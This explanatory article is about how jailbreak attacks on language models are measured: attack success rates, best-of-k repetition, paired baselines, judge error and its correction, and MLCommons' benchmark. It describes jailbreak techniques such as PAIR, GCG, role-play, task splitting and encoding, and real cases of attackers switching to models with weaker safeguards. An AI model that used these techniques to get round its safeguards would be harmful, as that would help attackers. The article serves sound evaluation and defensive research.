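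Real cases also show that attackers can switch to another model after a refusal, whereas a test normally records a failure and continues with the next request. Employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity abilities from Claude Fable after its safeguards degraded their attempts. They then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because, Anthropic reports, they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Even an accurate low success rate on Fable would therefore be little evidence of whether Zhipu got what it wanted.

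The reports also show what people want from the models. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 had used AI to develop malware, but only 54 had used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Testers could use such figures to choose more realistic requests, bearing in mind that the accounts are a selection.

Attribution is usually a matter of judgement. Anthropic has high confidence that two Iranian surveillance units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, but only low confidence that the person recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. News summaries can easily omit these confidence levels, and a table of "state-backed jailbreaks" based on such summaries would make the two attributions look equally firm.

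The findings also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it had observed in the last quarter of 2025. Apart from one case of illicit training, Anthropic's September cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable came out partway through the period those cases cover, so its near-absence may reflect stronger safeguards, less time on the market, or both.

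### Shared formats and exchange between companies

The most developed shared format is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against computer systems. It is separate from MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. Guru and colleagues mapped 13,873 observations to ATT&CK and found a category for every one. Verizon, the telecommunications company, used the mapping in its 2026 report on data breaches, which included 11 months of the data.

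ATT&CK describes what attackers do to prepare and carry out an intrusion, so its codes don't distinguish one jailbreak technique from another. If one attacker got malware from a model by claiming to be a student and another got it by splitting the task into smaller requests, both cases would be coded T1587.001, for malware development.

Guru and colleagues find a different gap in ATT&CK, which has no identifiers for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides for itself what to do next. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 had the highest possible score on their risk scale, but it used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to extend the catalogue. The additions that Guru and colleagues propose would record how autonomously the AI acted, but not how the user got it to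 cooperate.

Researchers on influence operations share the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far a campaign spreads across platforms and audiences. Anthropic put the Kenyan campaign in Category One because it stayed within a network of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. It put a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four because a radio station broadcast its content daily. Other companies can rate their cases on the same scale. The rating depends on the audience, so a campaign that needed no jailbreak can score higher than one that needed several.

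Companies also exchange information directly, mostly about particular operations. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan account. In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave details to Apple and Google, which run the app stores, and to the AI companies whose models the scammers had also used. Much of what Anthropic publishes for others to act on is indicators such as web domains, network addresses and account names. Another company can use these to find the same operator, but not to work out which technique to test its own model against.

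Anthropic's September report shows why a common field for jailbreaks would be useful. The report gives most operations a code and rates the reach of most influence campaigns, but it describes how attackers got past Claude's refusals only in prose. Adding ATLAS codes would help only if Anthropic also recorded the attacker's strategy, because the student's story and the split task would both be coded AML.T0054.

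## What an attack success rate counts

Tests can provide counts of attempts and successes, which threat-intelligence reports usually lack. But testers combine these counts in different ways and call nearly all of the results an attack success rate. Some of these differences in method can triple the rate for the same attack.

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

ASR = requests with a recorded success ÷ requests tested

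If a school tries to make its homework assistant reveal the answers to 50 quiz questions, and the judge records a success for 10 of them, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name is misleading, because the rate usually counts goals, such as getting one particular answer, rather than attacks. The school's ASR could be 20% whether it sent 50 messages or 5,000.

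Before using a rate, a reader therefore needs to know:

- which requests the testers used;
- how many attempts they made at each request, and what they changed between attempts;
- how they chose the best attempt, if they judged only one;
- what rule they used to turn the attempts into one result.

The exact target and the judge's errors matter too, and they can spoil a comparison even when all four of these match.

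### Two conditions for a comparison

If one jailbreak has an ASR of 65% and another has 40% on the same system, the first succeeded more often in that test. Calling it the better jailbreak is a broader claim, because it also covers requests and attempts that nobody tested. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, testers must specify what counts as a success, what population of requests the test represents, and what resources and access the attacker has.

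Their first condition for a meaningful comparison is "conceptual coherence", which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A higher survival rate on the new treatment wouldn't be a reason to prefer it, and recruiting more patients wouldn't help.

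The second condition, "measurement validity", is that each ASR accurately measures the probability it is supposed to estimate. An ASR can fail this condition if, for example, the "harmful" requests are harmless or the judge counts refusals as successes.

Running the same test on two models doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's prompts, the benchmark no longer measures what it measured on the old model. Results from different tests can also be comparable, as when a tester comparing toxic speech in English and French uses different prompts for each language but the same definition of toxic speech.

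### From attempts to one result

Suppose the school tries three versions of a role-play on four quiz questions, once each:

| Quiz question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Second | Success | Success | Failure |
| Third | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Fourth | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The school could report any of four rates from these twelve results:

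| Rule | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 4 of 12 attempts | 33% |
| Best single version | 2 of 4 questions, with version 1 | 50% |
| Any version succeeds | 3 of 4 questions | 75% |
| Every version succeeds | 0 of 4 questions | 0% |

Readers may not be able to tell from a rate's name which rule was used. Chu and colleagues, who tested 17 jailbreak methods, use "Top-1" for the rule that any success is enough. The paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the success rate of the best single version. The school could report a Top-1 rate of 75% under the first definition or 50% under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their rates ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

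If testers choose the best single version of an attack using the same requests on which they report its success rate, that rate may also overstate how well the version would do on new requests. Testers can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another.

The differences can be just as large in real tests. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested PAIR, an automated method in which one model refines prompts to use on another, against the small open model Mistral-7B. Across nine settings, the average ASR on 100 requests was 39.7%. The best setting reached 69%, and the three templates together reached 88% when each had the maximum number of rounds. An encoding attack with 36 settings averaged 15.9% and reached 81% at its best setting, but all 100 requests succeeded under at least one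 setting. The 81% figure is therefore far above what a typical setting achieved, but it also leaves out 19 requests that an attacker could have got through by trying other settings.

In MLCommons' October benchmark, Maple and colleagues report that an average of 18.65% of responses under attack were unsafe across all eleven attacks. They don't report the share of requests that succeeded under at least one attack, which can't be lower than 18.65% and is probably much higher. They first tried each attack in several configurations on about 15 other requests and kept those that worked best, so the average doesn't describe typical settings.

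At the other extreme, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, count a jailbreak as successful only if it passes all of *k* evaluations. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points, with PAIR falling from 96% to 80%. The test set had only ten prompts, so one prompt could move a rate by ten points, and the drop came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts. Even so, the paper shows that "ASR with *k* = 10" is ambiguous, because a report could use it for passing at least one of ten evaluations or for passing all ten. If each evaluation independently had a 50% chance of success, a prompt would pass at least one 99.9% of the time and all ten 0.1% of the time.

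### How repeated attempts raise the rate

A one-shot rate uses one response per request. A best-of-k rate counts a request as a success if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, this comes to 0.98, so a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on a single attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

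A one-shot rate doesn't show how much repeating a request would help, because that depends on how the successes are spread over the requests. For example, two systems could both have a one-shot rate of 2%. In system A, every request has a 2% chance of success on each attempt. In system B, 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
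| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

An attacker who can automate attempts would find A far easier to break, but the systems would look equally safe from their one-shot rates alone.

The number of attempts can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that makes small random changes to the text had the lower success rate with one attempt but the higher rate with 15.

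Running thousands of attempts is expensive, so Feng and colleagues predict the rate from fewer. They fit a curve to the success probabilities of the individual requests. Under this fit, the share of requests that have not succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where *N* is the number of attempts and α depends largely on how many requests have a very low chance of success. For example, if α is 0.5 and 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, about 87% should have succeeded after 1,000. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

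This is an easy way to compare two tests at the same number of attempts, if the testers kept the results for each request. But the fitted curve applies only to that combination of attack, target, judge and requests. It also assumes that every request has some chance of success, so it could overestimate the rate for a system like B as the number of attempts grows.

### Two comparisons from older studies

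Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined two published comparisons. Both used Llama 2 chat models from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the counting problems could arise with any model.

In the first, Huang and colleagues compared their method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one called GCG. They reported ASRs of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and concluded that their method was more effective. Generation Exploitation collects eight answers under each of 49 settings that control how the model selects words, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model ranks these answers, and the judge assesses only the top one. GCG adds a computed string of text to the request and refines it over 500 steps, but Huang and colleagues generated only one answer with the final string.

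The 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. The separate scoring model makes little difference, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that the rate rose only modestly when the judge chose the best answer instead. They suggest a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the strings from 392 of its 500 steps. Generation Exploitation might still score higher, but we can't tell from the published figures.

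They also checked whether the 49 settings made the model more vulnerable. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest "temperatures", the settings that make a model's choice of words most random, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the answers became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and a 2% chance per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. Most of the apparent effect of the settings came from combining randomness with repetition.

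In the second comparison, Chu and colleagues allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but gave their no-jailbreak baseline only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model without a jailbreak and collected 50 answers to each at a high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had a reported ASR of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

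The five-point difference shows that a single attempt is too weak a baseline for a best-of-50 attack. It doesn't show whether the best jailbreak beat plain repetition, because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-*k* rate for a new jailbreak show that it beats sending the plain request *k* times. Repetition may not explain all of the 83%, because many of the 160 requests were barely harmful.

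### Whether the requests are harmful

Chu and colleagues based their requests on the usage policies of major AI companies, with ten requests for each of 16 kinds of violation. Even without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of the requests on the first attempt. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate without a jailbreak reached 80% to 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were a poor test of safety, so the results may not mean that the models were very unsafe. The adult-content category, for example, included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. A model can answer these without violating any reasonable interpretation of the policies.

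They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, been borderline for seven, and been clearly acceptable for two. Many requests asked whether the model could do something, such as create campaign emails, without giving the details needed to do it. Llama 3 replied to one of these by asking for more information. It refused the one clear violation, a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

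Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's explicit ban. On a strict reading of the policy, only one request in ten could test that ban. A broader reading would also count most of the borderline requests, because the policy also forbade "facilitating" political campaigning. However, some of the answers were too generic to have helped a campaign much.

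Requests can also be too easy to refuse. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely so heavily on overtly alarming words that they don't resemble what real attackers write.

Comparisons between hazard categories have a further problem, because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. A model with a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may have received easier adult-content requests. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what users ask a deployed system, because it would then show which kind of harmful request succeeds more often in practice.

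MLCommons documented how it chose its requests, but they are not a random sample of real use either. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 practice prompts and ran them on 12 systems. They kept only the prompts that at least two systems had answered unsafely, then took the 75 in each hazard category that the most systems had answered safely. Two reviewers chose 24 of each 75, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to turn into jailbreaks.

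This is a sensible way to find harmful requests that most systems handle safely, so that there are safe responses for a jailbreak to overturn. However, it excludes any request that all 12 systems refused, which may include some of the most dangerous. The resulting rates don't measure how often a system answers hateful or violent requests in general.

### Subtracting a baseline

A test with a paired baseline sends each request twice, once plainly and once as a jailbreak, and scores both answers in the same way. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced this design for MLCommons and called the difference the resilience gap:

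resilience gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

The gap equals the ASR minus the unsafe-response rate for the plain requests. In the October benchmark, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% with jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The rate without jailbreaks was already more than half the rate with them, so a reader who saw only the 18.65% might have wrongly attributed all of it to jailbreaks.

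The baseline can also reverse the order of the hazard categories, as four of the eleven show:

| Hazard category | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Hate has the highest ASR of the four categories, but the attacks raised the ASR for violent crimes much more. Maple and colleagues explain that systems refused nearly all the plain requests about violent crimes, so the attacks had more refusals to overcome. They add that categories with high baselines have less room to rise. That can't be the whole explanation, because a category that starts at 20% can still rise by 80 points, and the ASR for sexual content fell.

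The baselines also come from small samples. Each category has 192 plain answers, from 24 requests and eight systems, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers. A few more would have changed the baseline noticeably, but not enough to remove a 15-point gap.

Three systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have detected the jailbreaks and refused them, failed to interpret the altered requests, or given harmful answers in a disguised form that the judge missed. Maple and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations, only the first of which would be good news for the developers.

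A gap near zero is also ambiguous because a jailbreak's opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 plain requests, and a jailbreak makes it refuse those 10 but give unsafe answers to 10 others. The gap is zero, but an attacker who tried each request with and without the jailbreak would succeed on 20. Testers who already have paired results could report how many requests the jailbreak unlocked and how many it caused the system to refuse, along with the difference.

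A baseline also doesn't make different tests comparable. The gap for text systems fell from 19.8 points in the 2025 version of the benchmark to 7.57 in the October version, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in safety, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The choice of systems alone could account for much of the fall. The three smaller systems in the October version had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones averaged roughly zero, and including more small systems would have produced a larger overall gap.

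### What testers should report

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare ASRs:

1. Define what the rate is meant to measure, including what counts as success and which requests and attackers the test represents.
2. Choose quantities that are comparable and would support the intended conclusion.
3. Check that complying with each request would really count as a success under that definition.
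4. Report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and jailbreak method, and correct the rates where its errors differ substantially.

The first two take little effort if testers follow them from the start, but are hard to apply afterwards. Testers can't convert a best-of-50 rate to a one-shot rate without the individual results, and Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier ones weren't detailed enough. For attacks with several settings, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend publishing the rate for each setting, the best and average rates, and the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting. Testers who report a best rate have usually run the other settings already, so calculating the extra figures takes little more work.

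Better reporting would also help explain why published success rates often can't be reproduced. When Maple and colleagues prepared attacks for the October benchmark, they could not always match the rates in the original papers. They attribute this partly to different definitions of success, and partly to newer targets and attacks tuned to a particular model.

These recommendations apply only to red teaming meant to produce a measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many red teams are looking for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody thought to test for, and don't need a rate for that. Microsoft's report on Skeleton Key, for example, gave developers a reason to fix the problem without a rate, but they could not tell from it which of the tested models was the most vulnerable.

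## How the scoring of answers changes the rate

Two tests can use the same requests, target and number of attempts and still produce very different success rates, because their judges count different answers as successes. Judges also make mistakes, which can make one technique or model look worse than an equal one.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a program that searches each answer for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and records a success if it finds none. The original tests of the GCG attack used this method. Anyone can repeat it exactly, but it checks only the wording. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges with three experts on 100 pairs of prompts and answers. GCG's judge marked 23% of the failed attacks as successes.

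A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples for the single task of scoring answers. The HarmBench request set comes with a classifier that detects whether an answer carries out the request. Llama Guard checks text against a list of risk categories, so it can miss harm that the list leaves out.

Other testers give a general-purpose language model a rubric, a written set of scoring instructions. Rubrics are easy to change, and they vary a lot in what they count as a successful jailbreak. According to *JailMeter*, Chu and colleagues' rubric accepts any answer related to the harmful request. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, requires the answer to be specific and convincing.

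Researchers check all these judges against human ratings, but those ratings also depend on how success is defined. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), raters counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the malicious code it wrote would not run. *JailMeter*'s raters counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, stayed on topic and satisfied the request. Two human-checked rates can therefore differ even if neither contains a mistake.

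Checking that harmful instructions would work is harder still, since testers can hardly try them out. According to *JailMeter*, Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse questions on easily checked subjects, such as mathematics, and then testing whether jailbroken models answered them correctly. *JailMeter* objects that such questions may not resemble real malicious requests.

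### Six answers, three rates

Suppose the school's quiz asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. A pupil tries a jailbreak on the homework assistant six times, and the school scores each answer under three rules.

| Assistant's answer | No refusal phrase | Names a city as the answer | Names the right city |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with the quiz." | Failure | Failure | Failure |
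| "I'm sorry, I shouldn't say, but it's Canberra." | Failure | Success | Success |
| "Sure! It's Sydney." | Success | Success | Failure |
| "Sure! Capital cities are a fascinating subject." | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "It's Canberra." | Success | Success | Success |
| "Which Australian cities do you know?" | Success | Failure | Failure |
| **Success rate** | **67%** | **50%** | **33%** |

The last rule gives half the rate of the first, though the assistant's behaviour is the same. The first rule is more lenient in some ways, but it misses the second answer, which reveals Canberra after an apology.

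The best rule depends on what the school is testing. If it is testing whether the assistant obeys its instructions, "Sydney" should count, because the assistant tried to answer. If it is testing whether pupils can cheat, only "Canberra" should count.

The fourth answer illustrates a problem that StrongREJECT made well known. As Gao (2026) summarises it in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning that the model did not refuse but gave little real content. Older rates that count every non-refusal therefore probably overstate how much harmful help attackers got.

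A jailbreak can also change the request itself, and the model may then give a willing answer that is no use for the original request. *JailMeter* rescored 11 jailbreak methods and found much lower success rates for some of them than their original papers reported, because rewording had moved the prompt away from the harmful request.

### Graded scores

Some judges give a grade instead of a pass or fail. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels, from explicit refusal (1) to full compliance (5). Level 3 was partial compliance, with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. The study counted answers at level 3 and above as harmful. With a threshold of 4, partial answers would not have counted as harmful.

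Reporting an average grade avoids having to choose a threshold for success, but it hides how the grades are distributed. Suppose one assistant always gives half an answer, graded 0.5 out of 1, and another gives a full answer half the time and otherwise refuses. Both average 0.5, but if only grades above 0.5 count as successful jailbreaks, the success rates are 0% for the first and 50% for the second. A report that gives the number of answers at each grade lets readers apply their own threshold.

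Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing pass or fail with a continuous score, but they calculate it from how similar the prompt is to the original request and how harmful the prompt looks. The score therefore rates the jailbreak's wording and doesn't measure how much help the target model gave.

### How a judge's mistakes move the rate

Once testers have defined success, they can calculate how the judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate. Let *a* be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes.

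The judge can record a success in two ways. Either the attack succeeds and the judge recognises it, with probability TPR × *a*, or the attack fails and the judge gets it wrong, with probability FPR × (1 − *a*). Adding these gives the rate that the test will report on average:

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60.

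| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The TPRs and FPRs can be calculated from the accuracy and the expected ASR. When half the attacks succeed, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.80 means that TPR exceeds FPR by 0.60. The expected ASR is the average of TPR and FPR. The judge misses more real successes on system A and counts more failed attacks as successes on system B, so B looks easier to jailbreak, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

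The size of the distortion also depends on the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a judge with the same error rates as system B's judge. Such a judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. If the true success rate were 5%, the measured rate would be about 33%, so strong safeguards would look much weaker than they are.

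### Correcting the rate

Testers who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system B, the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978. To apply it, testers need to estimate TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of the same kind of answers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge does better than guessing, meaning its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information about success, and the formula divides by zero.

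The correction becomes unstable well before that point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the uncertainty can grow sharply when the difference between TPR and FPR is small, because the formula divides by that difference. An error of one percentage point in the ASR becomes an error of 1.7 points in the corrected rate with system B's judge, and 10 points with a judge that has a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45.

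The human labels add uncertainty too. Suppose people have labelled 100 real successes and 100 real failures, and the true rate is 50%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 9 percentage points with system B's judge, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other answers. With the weaker judge, the interval runs from 0% to 100%.

A corrected rate is negative when the ASR is lower than the estimated FPR. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because an error rate was estimated from only three labels. A negative result means the estimated error rates don't fit the answers, so testers should collect more labels instead of rounding the result up to zero.

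### How well judges agree with people

Two studies from 2026 had several judges score answers that people had already labelled. *JailMeter* used 330 answers that GPT-4o-mini gave to 11 kinds of jailbreak, after removing those with obvious refusal phrases. Gao used 596 answers that HarmBench's developers had collected from many models to check their classifier. The false positive rates and success rates below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that the two studies report.

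| Judge | Answers | TPR | FPR | Judge's success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues' rubric | 330 | 99% | 91% | 92% | 22% |
| HarmBench classifier | 330 | 85% | 21% | 35% | 22% |
| HarmBench rubric | 330 | 81% | 21% | 34% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 330 | 26% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 330 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| *JailMeter*'s own method | 330 | 95% | 2% | 22% | 22% |
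| HarmBench classifier | 596 | 97% | 16% | 53% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 596 | 65% | 13% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a rubric | 596 | 17% | 1% | 8% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a rubric | 596 | 6% | 1% | 3% | 45% |

Depending on the judge, the rate could range from 0% to 92% on one set of answers and from 3% to 53% on the other. Many published differences between jailbreaks are smaller than these gaps.

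Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Chu and colleagues' rubric is less strict than the standard *JailMeter*'s raters applied, so many of its "false positives" may be correct under the rubric. The 330 answers were also unusually hard to judge, because they included no plain refusals. Gao did not tune the rubric for the three small general-purpose models, which may explain part of their low TPRs.

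The Llama Guard row shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. That judge found none of the 73 real successes, but it was 78% accurate because 78% of the answers were failures. Its reported rate cannot be corrected, because it would be 0% whatever the true rate was. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the same point about judges that check AI agents handling transactions. If such a judge misses most cases, a near-zero rate does not show how common the cases are.

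*JailMeter*'s own method did much better. It splits an answer into pieces, keeps those relevant to the harmful request, and refines the selection before deciding whether they form a complete response. This removes the stories, code and other padding that jailbreaks often produce. The method is slow, taking about ten model calls and 54 seconds per answer. A smaller model trained to imitate it needs one call and was 95% accurate, compared with 97% for the full method.

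These figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers wrote the definition, labelled the answers and recommended GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model partly because it matched those labels best. With GPT-4o, a more capable model, accuracy was 91%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method found only 7% of the real successes. StrongREJECT's rubric found none when it ran on GPT-5.1, apparently because the newer model applied the rubric's strict criteria more strictly. Identifying a judge therefore requires naming both the scoring method and the underlying model.

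*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results for automated judges. It uses 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models, under plain requests and four kinds of attack. StrongREJECT's trained classifier had marked all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges scored a balanced selection of the answers, and several did little better than guessing.

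But the title overstates the result. A normal test includes plain refusals, which most judges recognise easily, but the first classifier had already removed most of them. The study also can't show how many real successes that classifier missed, because nobody labelled the answers it marked as safe. The results are good evidence that judges do poorly on borderline answers, but weak evidence about their accuracy over a whole test.

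A majority vote among more judges can still repeat a mistake they share. The same study found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### A simpler correction and its limits

Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its recorded successes that are real. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. With the HarmBench classifier as the judge on the 596 answers, the corrected rate is 44%, close to the true 45%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the rate was already far too low at 8%, and the correction lowers it further. Gao acknowledges that the method doesn't help with judges like this one.

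Precision also changes with the true success rate, even if the judge's behaviour stays the same. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 84% on the 596 answers but only 53% on the 330, mostly because the second set contained fewer real successes. Suppose a tester applied the 84% to a safer target, where attacks really succeed 5% of the time. With the same TPR and FPR, the classifier would report a success rate of about 20%. Multiplying that by 84% would give 17%, more than three times the true rate, while the full correction would give 5%.

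Testers should therefore use the full correction when they have both error rates. They can use the same correction for a target with a different true success rate only if the judge's true and false positive rates stay the same, which they often don't.

### Why the errors vary

Jailbreak techniques can change the form of answers as well as their content. If the pupil asks for a reply in Base64, a judge that searches for "I'm sorry" will count an encoded refusal as a success, while a classifier that can't read Base64 will miss an encoded "Canberra". Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which add nonsense text may lead the target to make up answers that common judges mistake for harmful help. In one study they cite, the judge counted answers as successes when they contained only a special marker, such as the end-of-text marker.

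Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong, so even a target that refuses every time can have a recorded success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found an example on the small model Gemma 3 1B, where an attack that makes many random variations of a prompt had the highest reported ASR but the lowest once corrected for precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

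A judge's accuracy can also vary with the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. Gao's judges read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer, so they would miss harmful details that a long-winded model gave later. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% accurate on Gemma 27B's.

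### Why MLCommons withheld its results

MLCommons ran into this problem with its 2025 benchmark. It tested five candidate judges on 921 labelled items, after applying its jailbreaks to them, and their error rates were very different. If the true success rate were 20%, the five would report the following:

| Candidate | Real successes missed | Real failures flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 20% |
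|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

MLCommons chose the first because it considered missed harm worse than false alarms, while accepting that its accuracy would not be good enough for version 1.0. Candidate 4 would come closest to the true rate, but only because its missed harms and false alarms nearly cancel out, and it would still mislabel many individual answers.

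The chosen judge marked an average of 39.9% of text answers to jailbreak prompts as unsafe. Correcting for its error rates lowers this to about 19%. Without jailbreaks, it marked 20.1% as unsafe, and the same correction gives an impossible −18%. Unless the labelled sample was unrepresentative, the judge must have wrongly marked safe answers as unsafe less often when the prompt contained no jailbreak.

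Part of the published 19.8-point gap between the two conditions may therefore have come from the judge's errors. For example, if the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the safe plain answers and missed the same share of unsafe ones as before, the true gap would be about 5 points.

In February 2026, Maple and colleagues decided not to publish comparative results with their new classification. They had not measured the judge's reliability separately for each attack family, and wrote that such results could therefore mislead readers. An overall accuracy figure could hide poor accuracy on particular techniques. They made reliability for each attack family a criterion for the next release, which MLCommons had hoped to publish in the first quarter of 2026 but published in October.

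This was a sensible decision because the new scheme was mainly meant to compare families and categories of attack. In the October results, the rate of unsafe answers was more than 20 percentage points higher for role-play and templates than for direct overrides. A judge whose false positive rate was about 25 points higher for role-play could produce a gap of that size by itself. Readers need the error rates for each category to rule this out.

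### What a report should disclose

For others to rescore a success rate, a report should provide:

1. The responses, with the original requests and the judge's verdicts. It should say whether the judge saw the whole response, and, for a conversation, whether it saw every turn or only the last.
2. The full rubric or list of refusal phrases, including how it treats partial, wrong and off-topic answers.
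3. The exact version of the judge, including the underlying model and its settings.
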